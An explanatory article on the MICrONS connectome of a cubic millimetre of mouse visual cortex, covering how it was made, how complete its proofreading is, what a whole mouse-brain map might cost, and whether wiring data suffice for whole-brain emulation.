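# The MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex as evidence about when whole-brain emulation will arrive

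## What did MICrONS map, and how complete is the map?

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is a US-funded research project that mapped about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, the region of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Electron-microscope images show the cells in the tissue and the synapses, the contact points where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Films of the same tissue, taken in the last two weeks of the mouse's life, show tens of thousands of those neurons responding as the mouse watched videos. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025), published in *Nature* in April 2025, describes the whole dataset. The block is less than one per cent of a mouse brain, but no earlier map of mammalian tissue had combined wiring and activity at anything like this size.

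A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them. People who forecast brain emulation follow MICrONS because an emulation would need such a map. A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, and its internal causes may be quite different. The consortium's "digital twin" of the mouse, a neural network that predicts how the filmed neurons respond to new videos, is a simulation in this sense because it learned from the recordings and not from the wiring.

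Sebastian Seung, one of the leaders of MICrONS, says in Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* that the map opens the door to "a new era of realistic brain simulations". Davi Bock, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the project, told The New York Times (2025) that mapping the wiring of an entire mouse brain was "totally doable".

Most of the money for MICrONS came from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and the National Institutes of Health, neither of which was aiming for emulation. IARPA's programme page, *MICrONS*, gives the aim as closing the gap between human analysts and automated pattern recognition by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms. This appealed to the agency because, as Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme at its launch in 2016, explained in Scientific American's *The U.S. Government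 Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, an analyst may have to generalise from a single picture or a single record of a cyber attack. IARPA backed three teams. One planned to work on rats and another to trace connections with DNA barcodes. The third, from Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute for Brain Science and Princeton, produced the published map. IARPA reports that the programme delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that coped better with visual noise, a narrower result than the human-like learning it had set out to achieve.

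### From a living mouse to a wiring diagram

The Baylor researchers operated on 31 mice and chose one male. Its excitatory neurons, which push the cells they contact towards firing, carried a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. Filming that glow, called calcium imaging, gives a slow and indirect measure of firing. With its head fixed under the microscope, the mouse could walk on a treadmill while it watched clips from *The Matrix* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*, sports footage, computer-generated scenes and artificial patterns. The dataset includes fourteen scans, each with about 84 minutes of video. In eleven of them, the microscope recorded each neuron 6.3 times a second, whereas a spike, the voltage pulse by which a neuron signals, lasts about a millisecond.

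The mouse then went by air freight to the Allen Institute, where staff preserved the brain, stained the relevant block with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several neighbouring slices would sever the thin fibres that cross the gap. Partway through, they had to stop to trim the block and change the knife. This split the volume into two portions, with about 65 and 35 per cent of the slices, and the difference between them matters for almost every count below. Five automated electron microscopes then took about six months to image 26,652 of the slices at roughly 4 nanometres per pixel. The MICrONS Consortium left the first stretch of slices out of the reconstruction because it contained consecutive losses, and kept a region about 800 micrometres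 thick that was missing only about 0.1 per cent of its slices.

Software then stitched about 95 million image tiles into one picture per slice and aligned each slice with its neighbours. Neural networks corrected the distortions around cracks and folds, but large folds still caused most of the later tracing errors.

The Princeton team then did the segmentation, the automated step that assigns each part of the images to a cell. A neural network estimated how likely neighbouring points in the volume were to lie inside the same cell. Clustering software used those estimates to join points into fragments and fragments into cells. Separate networks found the synapses and identified the cell on either side of each one. To test the synapse detector, people marked 8,611 synapses by hand in 70 small blocks. The detector had a precision of 96 per cent (the share of its detections that were real) and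 a recall of 89 per cent (the share of real synapses it found) on these blocks. If the blocks are typical, about 21 million of the 524 million detections are false and about 62 million real synapses are missing.

Proofreading means correcting the segmentation where it has split one neuron into pieces or merged several into one. By 16 September 2024 the MICrONS Consortium had logged 1,046,656 edits, all in the larger portion. An automated workflow called NEURD made more than 164,000 of them. One campaign separated nearly all of the 17,753 neurons that the segmentation had fused into 7,050 objects.

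The last step was co-registration, which means matching each neuron in the films to the same neuron in the electron-microscope images. Experts first paired 2,934 landmarks, mostly cell bodies and branching points of blood vessels, so that software could align the two volumes with an average error of 3.8 micrometres. They then matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automated methods cover more cells with less certainty. Both methods gave the same match for 29,620 neurons, and these shared matches agreed with the experts' matches 89 per cent of the time.

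### Why the published counts differ

Press releases, papers and the project's website, MICrONS Explorer, give different totals for what sounds like the same thing, mostly because the figures cover different portions of the dataset or different kinds of cell.

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 200,000 cells | An estimate for both portions, including glia and other cells that are not neurons |
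| 120,000 neurons | An estimate for both portions |
| 84,035 neurons | Neurons that the segmentation shows as separate objects, in the larger portion only |
| About 75,900 neurons | Excitatory neurons filmed in the living mouse |
| 523 or 524 million synapses | Automatic detections in both portions |
| 1.6 or 2 petabytes | The released map and its data, or all the raw images |

The estimates are roughly consistent. Software found 144,120 cell nuclei in the larger portion, which has 65 per cent of the slices, implying about 220,000 cells in all. Scaling up the 84,035 neurons in the same way gives about 129,000, not far from the website's 120,000. The number of filmed neurons is also an estimate, because many cells appeared in more than one scan and the team had to merge duplicates by their position. The paper gives 75,909 and the website 75,902.

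Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025) gives a total of 523 million synapses, and NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025), issued the same day, gives 524 million. These look like roundings of the same number. Both announcements put the data at 1.6 petabytes, while the MICrONS Consortium reports 2 petabytes of raw images. Nobody explains this difference in data size, but the most likely reason is that the reconstruction leaves out about a quarter of the imaged slices.

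### What people have checked

Nearly everything in that table is the output of software, and its reliability depends on the part of the neuron. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, are fairly thick, and the software traces them well. When the MICrONS Consortium compared proofread dendrites with the automatic versions, 99 per cent of the inputs the software had assigned to a cell were correct. Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are much thinner, and the software often breaks them or joins them to the wrong cell. The project's own guidance, MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality*, states, "We thus do not trust axonal connectivity at all without additional proofreading." So for a typical synapse in the map, only the receiving neuron is known.

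The 2025 paper reports 1,433 neurons with proofread axons. People had removed the false merges from all of them but had traced the branches to very different lengths. Together these neurons supplied just over 900,000 connections to other neurons, or about 0.3 per cent of the 337 million synapses in the larger portion.

The count has grown since. In the release of 28 September 2026, MICrONS Explorer's *CAVE Query* lists 2,304 proofread axons:

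- 802 fully extended, meaning that someone followed every branch to its end and then went back to inspect each endpoint
- 1,382 partially extended, without that second check
- 120 traced mainly along the branches that run to other visual areas

Even these counts may slightly overstate how much of the map is finished. According to release notes from MICrONS Explorer (2026), the same table includes finished axons from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, whose cell bodies lie outside the block. Even if every entry is counted, 2,304 is under 3 per cent of the 84,035 segmented neurons, and the fully extended axons are about 1 per cent. The total rose by about 870 in two years. At that pace the rest of the larger portion would take nearly two centuries, although nobody is trying to finish it that way. Researchers choose neurons to suit particular studies, so the proofread cells are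 not a random sample. The smaller portion has had no proofreading.

Some later papers overstate how much of MICrONS has been proofread. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can proofread, describes MICrONS as containing about 200,000 proofread neurons. That figure is the estimate for all cells, including glia, and people have proofread the axons of roughly 1% of them. The error doesn't affect the benchmark, which draws on the log of actual edits, but a reader who took the figure as a measure of progress would be badly misled. *BioNIC* (2026), which uses the wiring data to design an image classifier, also describes the dataset as proofread and fully reconstructed, without qualification.

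The map is most complete for neurons whose axons and dendrites have been fully proofread. The MICrONS Consortium works through one example, an excitatory neuron from the upper layers of primary visual cortex. It makes 1,412 output synapses inside the volume. Of these, 1,053 land on identifiable cells, meaning objects with exactly one nucleus: 662 on excitatory neurons, 275 on inhibitory neurons (which quiet their targets) and 116 on cells that the software could not classify reliably. The other 359, about a quarter, land on orphan fragments, which are stretches of dendrite or detached spine heads (the tips of the small knobs on which many synapses sit) that nobody has joined to a cell. Only 365 of the neuron's output synapses lead to a cell with a matching recording. Across the proofread neurons, between 60 and 95 per cent of outputs reach a known cell body, depending on the neuron's type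 and location. These counts exclude any synapses outside the block, because axons that continue into the rest of the brain are cut off at its edge.

### Crick's impossible request

In 1979 Francis Crick advised neuroscientists not to ask for the impossible. His examples included an exact map of the connections in one cubic millimetre of brain, and a record of the firing of every neuron in it. Announcements of the MICrONS map in 2025 recalled the remark because the mapped volume is of similar size. Princeton University announced that the exact wiring diagram "is complete", though the same announcement noted that proofreading continues. The Allen Institute wrote more carefully that the task had come one step closer, and the MICrONS Consortium calls its result "a first draft". Crick's standard will be met when the segmentation is complete and most of the cells have recordings that resolve single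 spikes.

The wiring half is closer to complete than the other half. The images have been taken and the dendrites are well reconstructed. The remaining work is mostly tracing axons, which is slow and expensive but needs no new tissue. Some of the tracing may never be exact, since even expert proofreaders find branch tips they cannot follow in the images.

The activity recordings are less complete than the figure of 75,900 neurons suggests. The team filmed only excitatory cells, in layers 2 to 5 of the cortex's six, so the map has no activity for its inhibitory neurons. The team also never recorded all 75,900 cells at once. It filmed them over several days, in scans that averaged about 8,200 cell bodies each. Hand-checked matches between film and anatomy cover fewer than a fifth of the segmented neurons. More matching will raise that share, and better software may extract more from the films,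 but no one can make the missing recordings, because the mouse died in March 2018.

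## What did it cost, and what would a whole mouse brain take?

IARPA committed $100 million to MICrONS at its launch, as Scientific American reported in 2016, and GeekWire gave the same figure when it covered the finished map in 2025. The money covered the whole programme, including the map. It went to three teams under six contracts, and each team had to work on brain theory and machine learning as well as collecting and processing data. The team that made the map had three of the contracts, one of which brought the Allen Institute $18.7 million. If Baylor and Princeton received similar amounts, IARPA paid about $55 million for the cubic millimetre, on top of whatever NIH contributed. This is a guess, but the true figure is very likely below $100 million.

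Each team had proposed a five-year plan, and Eyewire's *The MICrONS Explorer*, a blog post about the public data release, also gives the project's duration as five years. The full description in *Nature* came out nine years after the launch. Part of the budget went on things that a second cubic millimetre would not need again, such as the segmentation software.

A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the block, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Multiplying $100 million by 500, to get $50 billion, gives a poor estimate of the cost because so much of the $100 million went on other work. Pricing the imaging and the proofreading separately is more useful, because new machines have already made imaging far cheaper and proofreading accounts for most of the remaining cost.

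### Imaging: from 1,200 microscope-years to about 100

The MICrONS team ran five electron microscopes for about half a year, or 2.5 microscope-years, to image roughly 0.93 cubic millimetres. At that rate, a brain of about 450 cubic millimetres would take some 1,200 microscope-years. Newer machines split the electron beam into as many as 91 smaller beams that each scan a separate patch of tissue. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, estimates that twenty of these machines could image a mouse brain in about four years, or 80 microscope-years. This estimate assumes a brain of 500 cubic millimetres, a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, and machines that each image 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second around the clock. The report also gives a low-end speed of 100 million voxels per second after accounting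 for downtime and sample changes, which would double the total to 160 microscope-years.

The same survey contains a second, less favourable estimate of 40 to 50 machines for five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues scaled this up from a project that plans to image as much as 10 cubic millimetres in five years with two 91-beam microscopes. But a whole brain is about 45 times that volume, so imaging it in the same time should take about 90 machines. Perhaps they expect the project's microscopes to be idle half the time, or they scaled up from one machine by mistake.

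Wellcome, a British health-research charity, published *Scaling up connectomics* in 2023 as a plan for mapping a full mouse brain, and several later writers rely on it. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the plan estimates that imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. That is $10–15 million per microscope, which is plausible because Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of an advanced one at up to $10 million, with similar maintenance costs over three to five years. But they also quote running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, and at those rates the same 100 microscope-years would cost between $0.9 billion and $4.4 billion. The lower estimate depends on buying the microscopes outright and keeping them busy.

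MICrONS produced 2 petabytes of images, so a whole mouse brain at the same resolution would produce nearly 1,000 petabytes, or about one exabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues arrive at the same total. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) puts the cost of storing that much raw data in the cloud at more than $1 billion. This cost is probably avoidable, because one compression method shrinks electron-microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the later reconstruction, which would bring an exabyte down to about 8 petabytes.

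### Proofreading: one estimate, several prices

Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading the local axon of an excitatory neuron in mouse cortex, one of the hardest cases, takes about 40 hours. At $10 an hour for outsourced work, that costs $400. Spending as long on each of the 84,035 segmented neurons in the larger MICrONS portion would take 3.4 million hours, or a year's work for 1,700 people, and cost $34 million.

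At $400 each, checking the roughly 70 million neurons of a whole mouse brain would cost $28 billion. This is almost certainly too high, because most of those neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with far less wiring to check. The estimate is too low for the many cortical neurons that send branches to distant regions, because the 40 hours cover only the part of the axon near the cell body, but these long-range cells are a minority.

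Wellcome's summary puts the job at about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. For 70 million neurons, at 2,000 working hours a year, that is just under three hours each. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* gives 33 person-years for proofreading a fruit fly brain with about 140,000 neurons, or just under half an hour per neuron. Wellcome's figure therefore implies that an average mouse neuron takes about six times as long as a fly neuron and one-fourteenth as long as a difficult cortical one, which seems reasonable.

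People who cite the Wellcome report disagree about what those person-years would cost. Payne and Schons both take from it a figure of $7–21 billion for proofreading. Payne's total is inconsistent with his own breakdown of $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would be $14–30 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Schons, cite the report for a cost that could reach "upwards of $1 billion". Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives $10 billion and about 15 years for the whole map.

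Wages could account for most of the gap. At $10 an hour, 100,000 person-years cost $2 billion, which fits "upwards of $1 billion". The $7–21 billion range implies $35–105 an hour, closer to what a trained scientist in a rich country costs an employer. Since neither rate is absurd, person-years are the better measure to use, and any dollar figure for proofreading should state the wage it assumes.

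### What could make proofreading cheaper

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, automates much of the checking. It first segments the images into fragments and generates many possible ways to join them into neurons. A neural network trained on thousands of human-verified neurons then scores each candidate shape and rejects the implausible ones. In a test on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex, its error rate was about a tenth of the best earlier method's. Its developers report that people could proofread up to 84 times faster.

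The factor of 84 is relative to an earlier estimate for a whole mouse brain, which seems to have been higher than Wellcome's. Schons puts PATHFINDER's rate at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If he means an hour of a proofreader's time, a whole brain would take 6.7 million hours, or about 3,300 person-years. That is about a thirtieth of Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, but still enormous. The remaining work would cost $67 million at $10 an hour, and between $230 million and $700 million at the higher wages.

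It is not yet clear whether the gain carries over to other datasets. The test images were of high quality and came from a method that thins the tissue with an ion beam before scanning it. Zanichelli and colleagues say the result would be a step change if others can validate it on other kinds of images. They report a more modest improvement on images closer to those of MICrONS. In a newer dataset from the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, proofreading one type of axon took a fifth of the effort. A similar gain in the cortex would cut the cost per neuron from $400 to about $80.

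Another way to save labour is to train software on proofreaders' past decisions. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Autoproof*, using the nervous system of a male fruit fly, which is an easier case than a mouse brain. Their model could deliver 90 per cent of the value of one proofreading workflow at 20 per cent of the cost. In a second test, it attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. This raised the share of connections in the finished map by only 1.3 percentage points, so progress on the last part of a connectome is slow even with automation.

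E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses viruses to carry the genes for 18 protein tags into the brain. Each neuron makes a random combination of these tags, which serves as its barcode. Expansion microscopy then swells the tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve fine structures, and researchers read the tags in several rounds of staining. If a fibre disappears in a damaged slice and emerges further on, software can match the two ends by their barcode, which electron microscopy does not provide.

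*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in mouse hippocampus in which automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single colour. The pilot covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres, a hundredth of the MICrONS volume, and the improvement applies only to the neurons that carried barcodes. Getting barcodes into the rest is a serious obstacle. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20 per cent of cells, and they conclude that nobody can yet map a whole brain with barcodes.

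Expansion microscopy can also replace the electron microscope without any barcodes. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, LICONN. The team swelled mouse cortex about sixteenfold in each direction, stained nearly all its protein, and imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours on a standard light microscope. The resolution was about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth, and the tracing was about as accurate as with electron microscopy. LICONN can also show which synapses excite and which inhibit, as well as the direct electrical junctions between cells that electron microscopes tend to miss.

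Zanichelli and colleagues see speed as LICONN's main weakness, but the problem is less serious than it sounds. At 6.5 hours per thousandth of a cubic millimetre, imaging a whole mouse brain would take about 330 microscope-years. That is several times slower than the best electron microscopes but nearly four times faster than the machines MICrONS used, and the equipment costs far less. The estimate excludes the time needed to expand and stain hundreds of cubic millimetres of tissue, which no one has tried at this resolution. LICONN also does not by itself reduce the need for proofreading. Tavakoli and colleagues traced their neurons with the same kind of software used in electron microscopy, and people then corrected the results.

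### Could it cost $100 million?

In his 2026 essay, Schons argues that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER have together opened a path to a full mouse connectome "in about five years for $100 million". Later in the essay, he puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and each further one in the tens of millions, assuming that software has mostly automated proofreading by then. By those figures, $100 million is too low for the first connectome, whose cost includes the microscopes.

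Payne's costs for each step, which he adapted from Wellcome, show how many things have to succeed. The table's right-hand column applies the savings he expects from PRISM.

| Step | With electron microscopy | With PRISM, if all goes as Payne hopes |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | $30 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | Close to nothing |
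| Total | $8–22 billion | About $40–110 million |

A cost of $100 million is possible on paper, but only if almost all the proofreading is eliminated. If 5 per cent of it remained, that alone would cost between $350 million and $1 billion at the wages used for the middle column. Automating the proofreading wouldn't be enough on its own, because the first two steps cost $1.1 billion with electron microscopes and today's segmentation. The low figure requires all three savings at once, and so far E11 Bio has demonstrated them only in part and on a tiny volume. Schons's figure of "low hundreds of millions" allows for some of these savings to fall short, and is still optimistic but no longer outlandish.

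The five-year forecast is harder to defend. E11 Bio made the same forecast in December 2024, based on a roughly tenfold increase in imaged volume every year. A whole brain is 45,000 times the pilot's volume of 0.01 cubic millimetres, so reaching it would take almost five consecutive years of tenfold growth. Wellcome recommended a goal of 10 to 15 years, counting from 2023.

### The next step is ten cubic millimetres

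Before anyone attempts a whole brain, several groups want to map pieces about ten times the size of the MICrONS block. NIH started BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme that grew out of MICrONS, in 2023. It funds 11 projects over five years, two of which aim for volumes of up to 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain:

- A Harvard-led group with a budget of $33 million is working on the hippocampus. Google Research is a partner and announced its part in Januszewski (2023), in *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain*.
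- An Allen Institute group, which received about $6.1 million in its first year, is working on the loop that connects the cortex with the thalamus and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. This is the project with two 91-beam microscopes.

A change in NIH's funding priorities disrupted the Harvard project early in 2025. By that September, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH's support. They report no such disruption at the Allen Institute. Neither group had finished its map by then, and the MICrONS block was still the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain. Schons, writing in 2026, says the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of the brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.

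The Harvard budget is also a better guide to prices than the $100 million for MICrONS, because it covers imaging, reconstructing and proofreading a specific volume. It comes to $3.3 million per cubic millimetre, or about $1.5 billion for a whole brain, assuming the group could have finished within its budget, which nobody knows. Larger projects should be cheaper per cubic millimetre, and the group set its budget before PATHFINDER arrived. Even so, $3.3 million is 15 times the $220,000 per cubic millimetre that Schons's $100 million would allow.

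This work also has support from outside the United States. In 2024 Wellcome funded *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, a British project that aims to map whole vertebrate brains, including those of mammals. Gregory Jefferis, lead author of the 2023 Wellcome report, is one of the grantholders.

### Why there is no reliable trend line

Zanichelli and colleagues warn that no one can yet draw a precise historical trend for the methods that trace and correct neurons. This makes it hard to predict from these improvements when a mouse brain will become affordable. Published results differ in computing power, image quality and what the researchers were trying to reconstruct. A new method may look ten times better than an old one partly because it was used on cleaner tissue, as may be true of PATHFINDER. Zanichelli and colleagues propose that everyone report the same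 measures, such as errors, hours of human labour and computing operations per cubic micrometre.

The survey graphs total cost per neuron, which falls from about $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans* in the 1980s to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But the points come from different animals, and worm, fly and fish neurons take different amounts of work to map. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron for rodents, so adding a mouse at today's cost would turn the line upwards.

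## Is a wiring map enough to run a brain?

Cheaper imaging and proofreading will bring a mouse connectome closer, but they will bring an emulation closer only if the connectome is the main thing missing. A connectome shows which neurons connect. To run a model, researchers also need to know how strongly each synapse acts, what makes each neuron fire and how both change with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function directly from structure "an unsolved challenge". They expect mapping ever-larger brains to become feasible while recordings of single cells in those brains stay limited for the foreseeable future.

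### What the MICrONS data leave out

Even if people traced every axon in the block, the dataset would lack several things that a working model may need:

- Receptors and ion channels, the proteins that determine how a neuron responds to a signal and when it fires. Electron microscopes capture shape and very little chemistry, so two synapses that look alike may act differently.
- Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond.
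- Plasticity, the changes in synapses and wiring by which a brain learns. The images show the tissue at a single moment.
- Inputs from outside the block. Axons arrive from the thalamus and the rest of the cortex, but nobody recorded the cells that send them.
- Fast recordings of all the cells together. The MICrONS Consortium filmed only some of the excitatory neurons at a time, and in most scans about 160 milliseconds passed between frames, which is too long to show which of two neurons fired first.

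Nobody knows how many of these an emulation could do without. Some of the chemistry could be mapped, because expansion microscopy preserves labels that identify receptors and other proteins. Recording enough neural activity is harder. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest calcium-imaging experiments in mice record from about one million cortical neurons, and no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

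### What MICrONS found about wiring and activity

Neuroscientists have long suspected that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, which they call "like-to-like" wiring. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, tested this on 148 neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 of the neurons they form synapses with. They compared these connected neurons with two sets of controls. The first was neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon without forming a synapse, and the second was neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close.

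The main measure of similarity was how closely two neurons' responses rose and fell together across 250 short videos. The mouse had seen only six clips repeatedly, so the project's digital twin supplied predicted responses for the rest. The results also held with the real recordings. Neurons that an axon contacted were the most similar to the cell it came from, those it passed close to without contacting were less similar, and those further away were the least similar. This held both within and between visual areas. Whether a passing axon formed a synapse depended on what the two neurons responded to, and hardly at all on whether they responded to the same part of the visual field.

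The tendency of neurons with similar responses to connect is real but weak. Within primary visual cortex, an axon forms only about one synapse for every millimetre it runs close to another neuron's dendrites, and the rate is higher when the two neurons respond similarly. Similar neurons also have slightly larger synapses between them. The reported correlation is 0.032, which would explain 0.1 per cent of the variation in size, but the P value given for the same test on 6,608 connected pairs implies a correlation nearer 0.12. Even that would explain only about 1 per cent. Incomplete tracing probably put some connected pairs among the controls, so the effect of similarity on whether neurons connect may be somewhat larger than measured. A later study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found the same tendency in 706 connected pairs using different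 measures of similarity, but these pairs came from the same mouse.

These results describe averages over many pairs of neurons. An emulation requires the reverse inference, from one neuron's particular connections to what it will do.

The digital twin is a simulation that predicts the activity of individual neurons without using the wiring. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained its core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight other mice. They then kept the core fixed and fitted the remaining parts to the MICrONS mouse, using about 42 minutes of data per scan. The inputs are the video and the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed. On new natural videos, the typical correlation between predicted and real responses was between 0.58 and 0.76 depending on the scan, where 1 is the best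 that noise in the recordings allows. In other mice, the same approach predicted responses to kinds of images not used in training, such as moving dots.

A model that uses the wiring gives a better idea of how much a map contributes. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 67,000 neurons that represents typical mouse visual cortex. The network combines connection probabilities from MICrONS and a second electron-microscopy dataset with laboratory measurements of how 19 types of cell fire and how strong their synapses are. Another 17,400 artificial units stand in for the thalamus.

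Before training on recordings, the network was stable, and its neurons' preference for particular directions of motion was already close to that of real neurons. But their firing rates were far too low, scoring only 0.21 for similarity to real ones. Training changed the strengths of the synapses but not which neurons they joined, and raised the score to 0.80 for spontaneous activity and 0.70 for responses to moving stripes. The improvement carried over to natural images, which were not used in training. So the anatomy and cell measurements were a good starting point, but the model needed recordings from living mice before it behaved much like cortex.

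### Different settings, same activity

Recordings do not always determine the missing values either. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, and B's firing rate equals A's rate times the strength of the synapse times B's gain, or how readily B responds. B fires at six times A's rate whether the strength is 3 and the gain is 2 or the strength is 2 and the gain is 3, so recording the two cells under these conditions cannot show which model is right. A neuromodulator that adds one unit of input to B would raise B's rate by 2 in the first model and by 3 in the second, so at most one of them would still predict B's rate correctly.

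Networks with different parameters can behave in much the same way. This is called parameter degeneracy, and it gets worse in larger networks. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes 47 model networks of the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that all performed the task the modellers had set. Four of them had very similar activity and performance but very different synaptic strengths, and in one of those four a whole class of cells never fired.

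A connectome can rule out many of these alternatives. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested this with pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stood in for the brain. A "student" network had the same wiring but was not given the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as their gains. They trained the student to match the recorded activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance when the student had the teacher's wiring, but the predictions failed when it did not.

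The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly how many independent patterns it contains), not on the size of the network. This is encouraging for mouse connectomics, because researchers might not have to record most of the brain. Wiring without any recordings is much less useful. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a talk on the same theory, Beiran reports that the connectome is often not enough to determine how a network behaves, even when the network performs a known task.

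It is unclear how far the result applies to a mouse. The students had the teacher's complete wiring, which MICrONS does not provide. Two of the teachers used real connectomes, both from flies. One of those was the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing, which is essentially a single angle, so a few recordings can capture much of the circuit's activity. The cortex of a mouse watching films probably produces many more independent patterns. Some evidence suggests that a simple description of cortex might still work. In *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces*, a compressed version of the wiring accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in how similar neurons' activity was, against 56 per cent for the full wiring. But knowing that two neurons behave alike is far from enough to predict what either of them will do.

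### Forty years with the worm's connectome

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons. John White, in Sydney Brenner's research group, produced a nearly complete map of them in 1986, but there is still no full emulation. An essay in the magazine Asterisk recounts the attempts. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University published a model that responded to virtual pokes on the head. The researchers didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. OpenWorm, a volunteer-led project begun in 2011, has made little progress in the past decade because it lacks data. David Dalrymple, working on a parallel project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012.

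People who favour emulation reply that the worm modellers lacked recordings of neural activity. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues describe today's models as "severely data-constrained", and note that datasets with wiring and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare. For decades, researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by attaching an electrode to it, and could manage about three neurons at a time. Microscopes can now film activity across the worm's whole brain at once. The Asterisk essay argues that such films, collected from thousands of worms, would supply the missing values.

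That explanation is reasonable, but it supports the objection to extrapolating from MICrONS. If a lack of recordings could hold up work on 300 neurons for decades after the map was finished, work on the mouse could also be held up for a long time after its map is finished. The mouse is also harder to record, because light microscopes can image only about 750 micrometres into tissue. Recording activity is not always enough, either. Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that switch particular neurons on or off, because these can distinguish between models that passive recordings cannot.

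Larval zebrafish may be a fairer test. Their brains are small and transparent enough for calcium imaging to record activity in nearly every neuron. By September 2025, researchers had also imaged several whole brains at synaptic resolution and begun proofreading the reconstructions.

### What the fly models can do

Results from fruit flies are more favourable to connectomics. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring of an adult fly's brain into a model with about 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers used software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to determine whether its synapses excite or inhibit. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted that the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, would fire. The model has also predicted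 activity involved in grooming. Shuffling the strengths of the connections changed the model's activity a great deal, so that activity depended partly on the details of the wiring.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, went further with a smaller part of the brain. They gave a network the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting system and trained it on a visual task. The network then predicted the activity of real neurons without having been trained on recordings of them. This is a counterexample to the claim that structure cannot reveal function, but the method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Ito and colleagues chose not to train their mouse model on a task because they thought it unlikely that any single computation captures the full role of primary visual cortex.

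In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company that employs Shiu, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined Shiu's brain model to existing models of the fly's body and visual system. The model brain controls the body through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain, and the team chose by hand how strongly each affects movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, generate the walking movements. The company calls the visual system "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on behaviour. It also warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone is sufficient.

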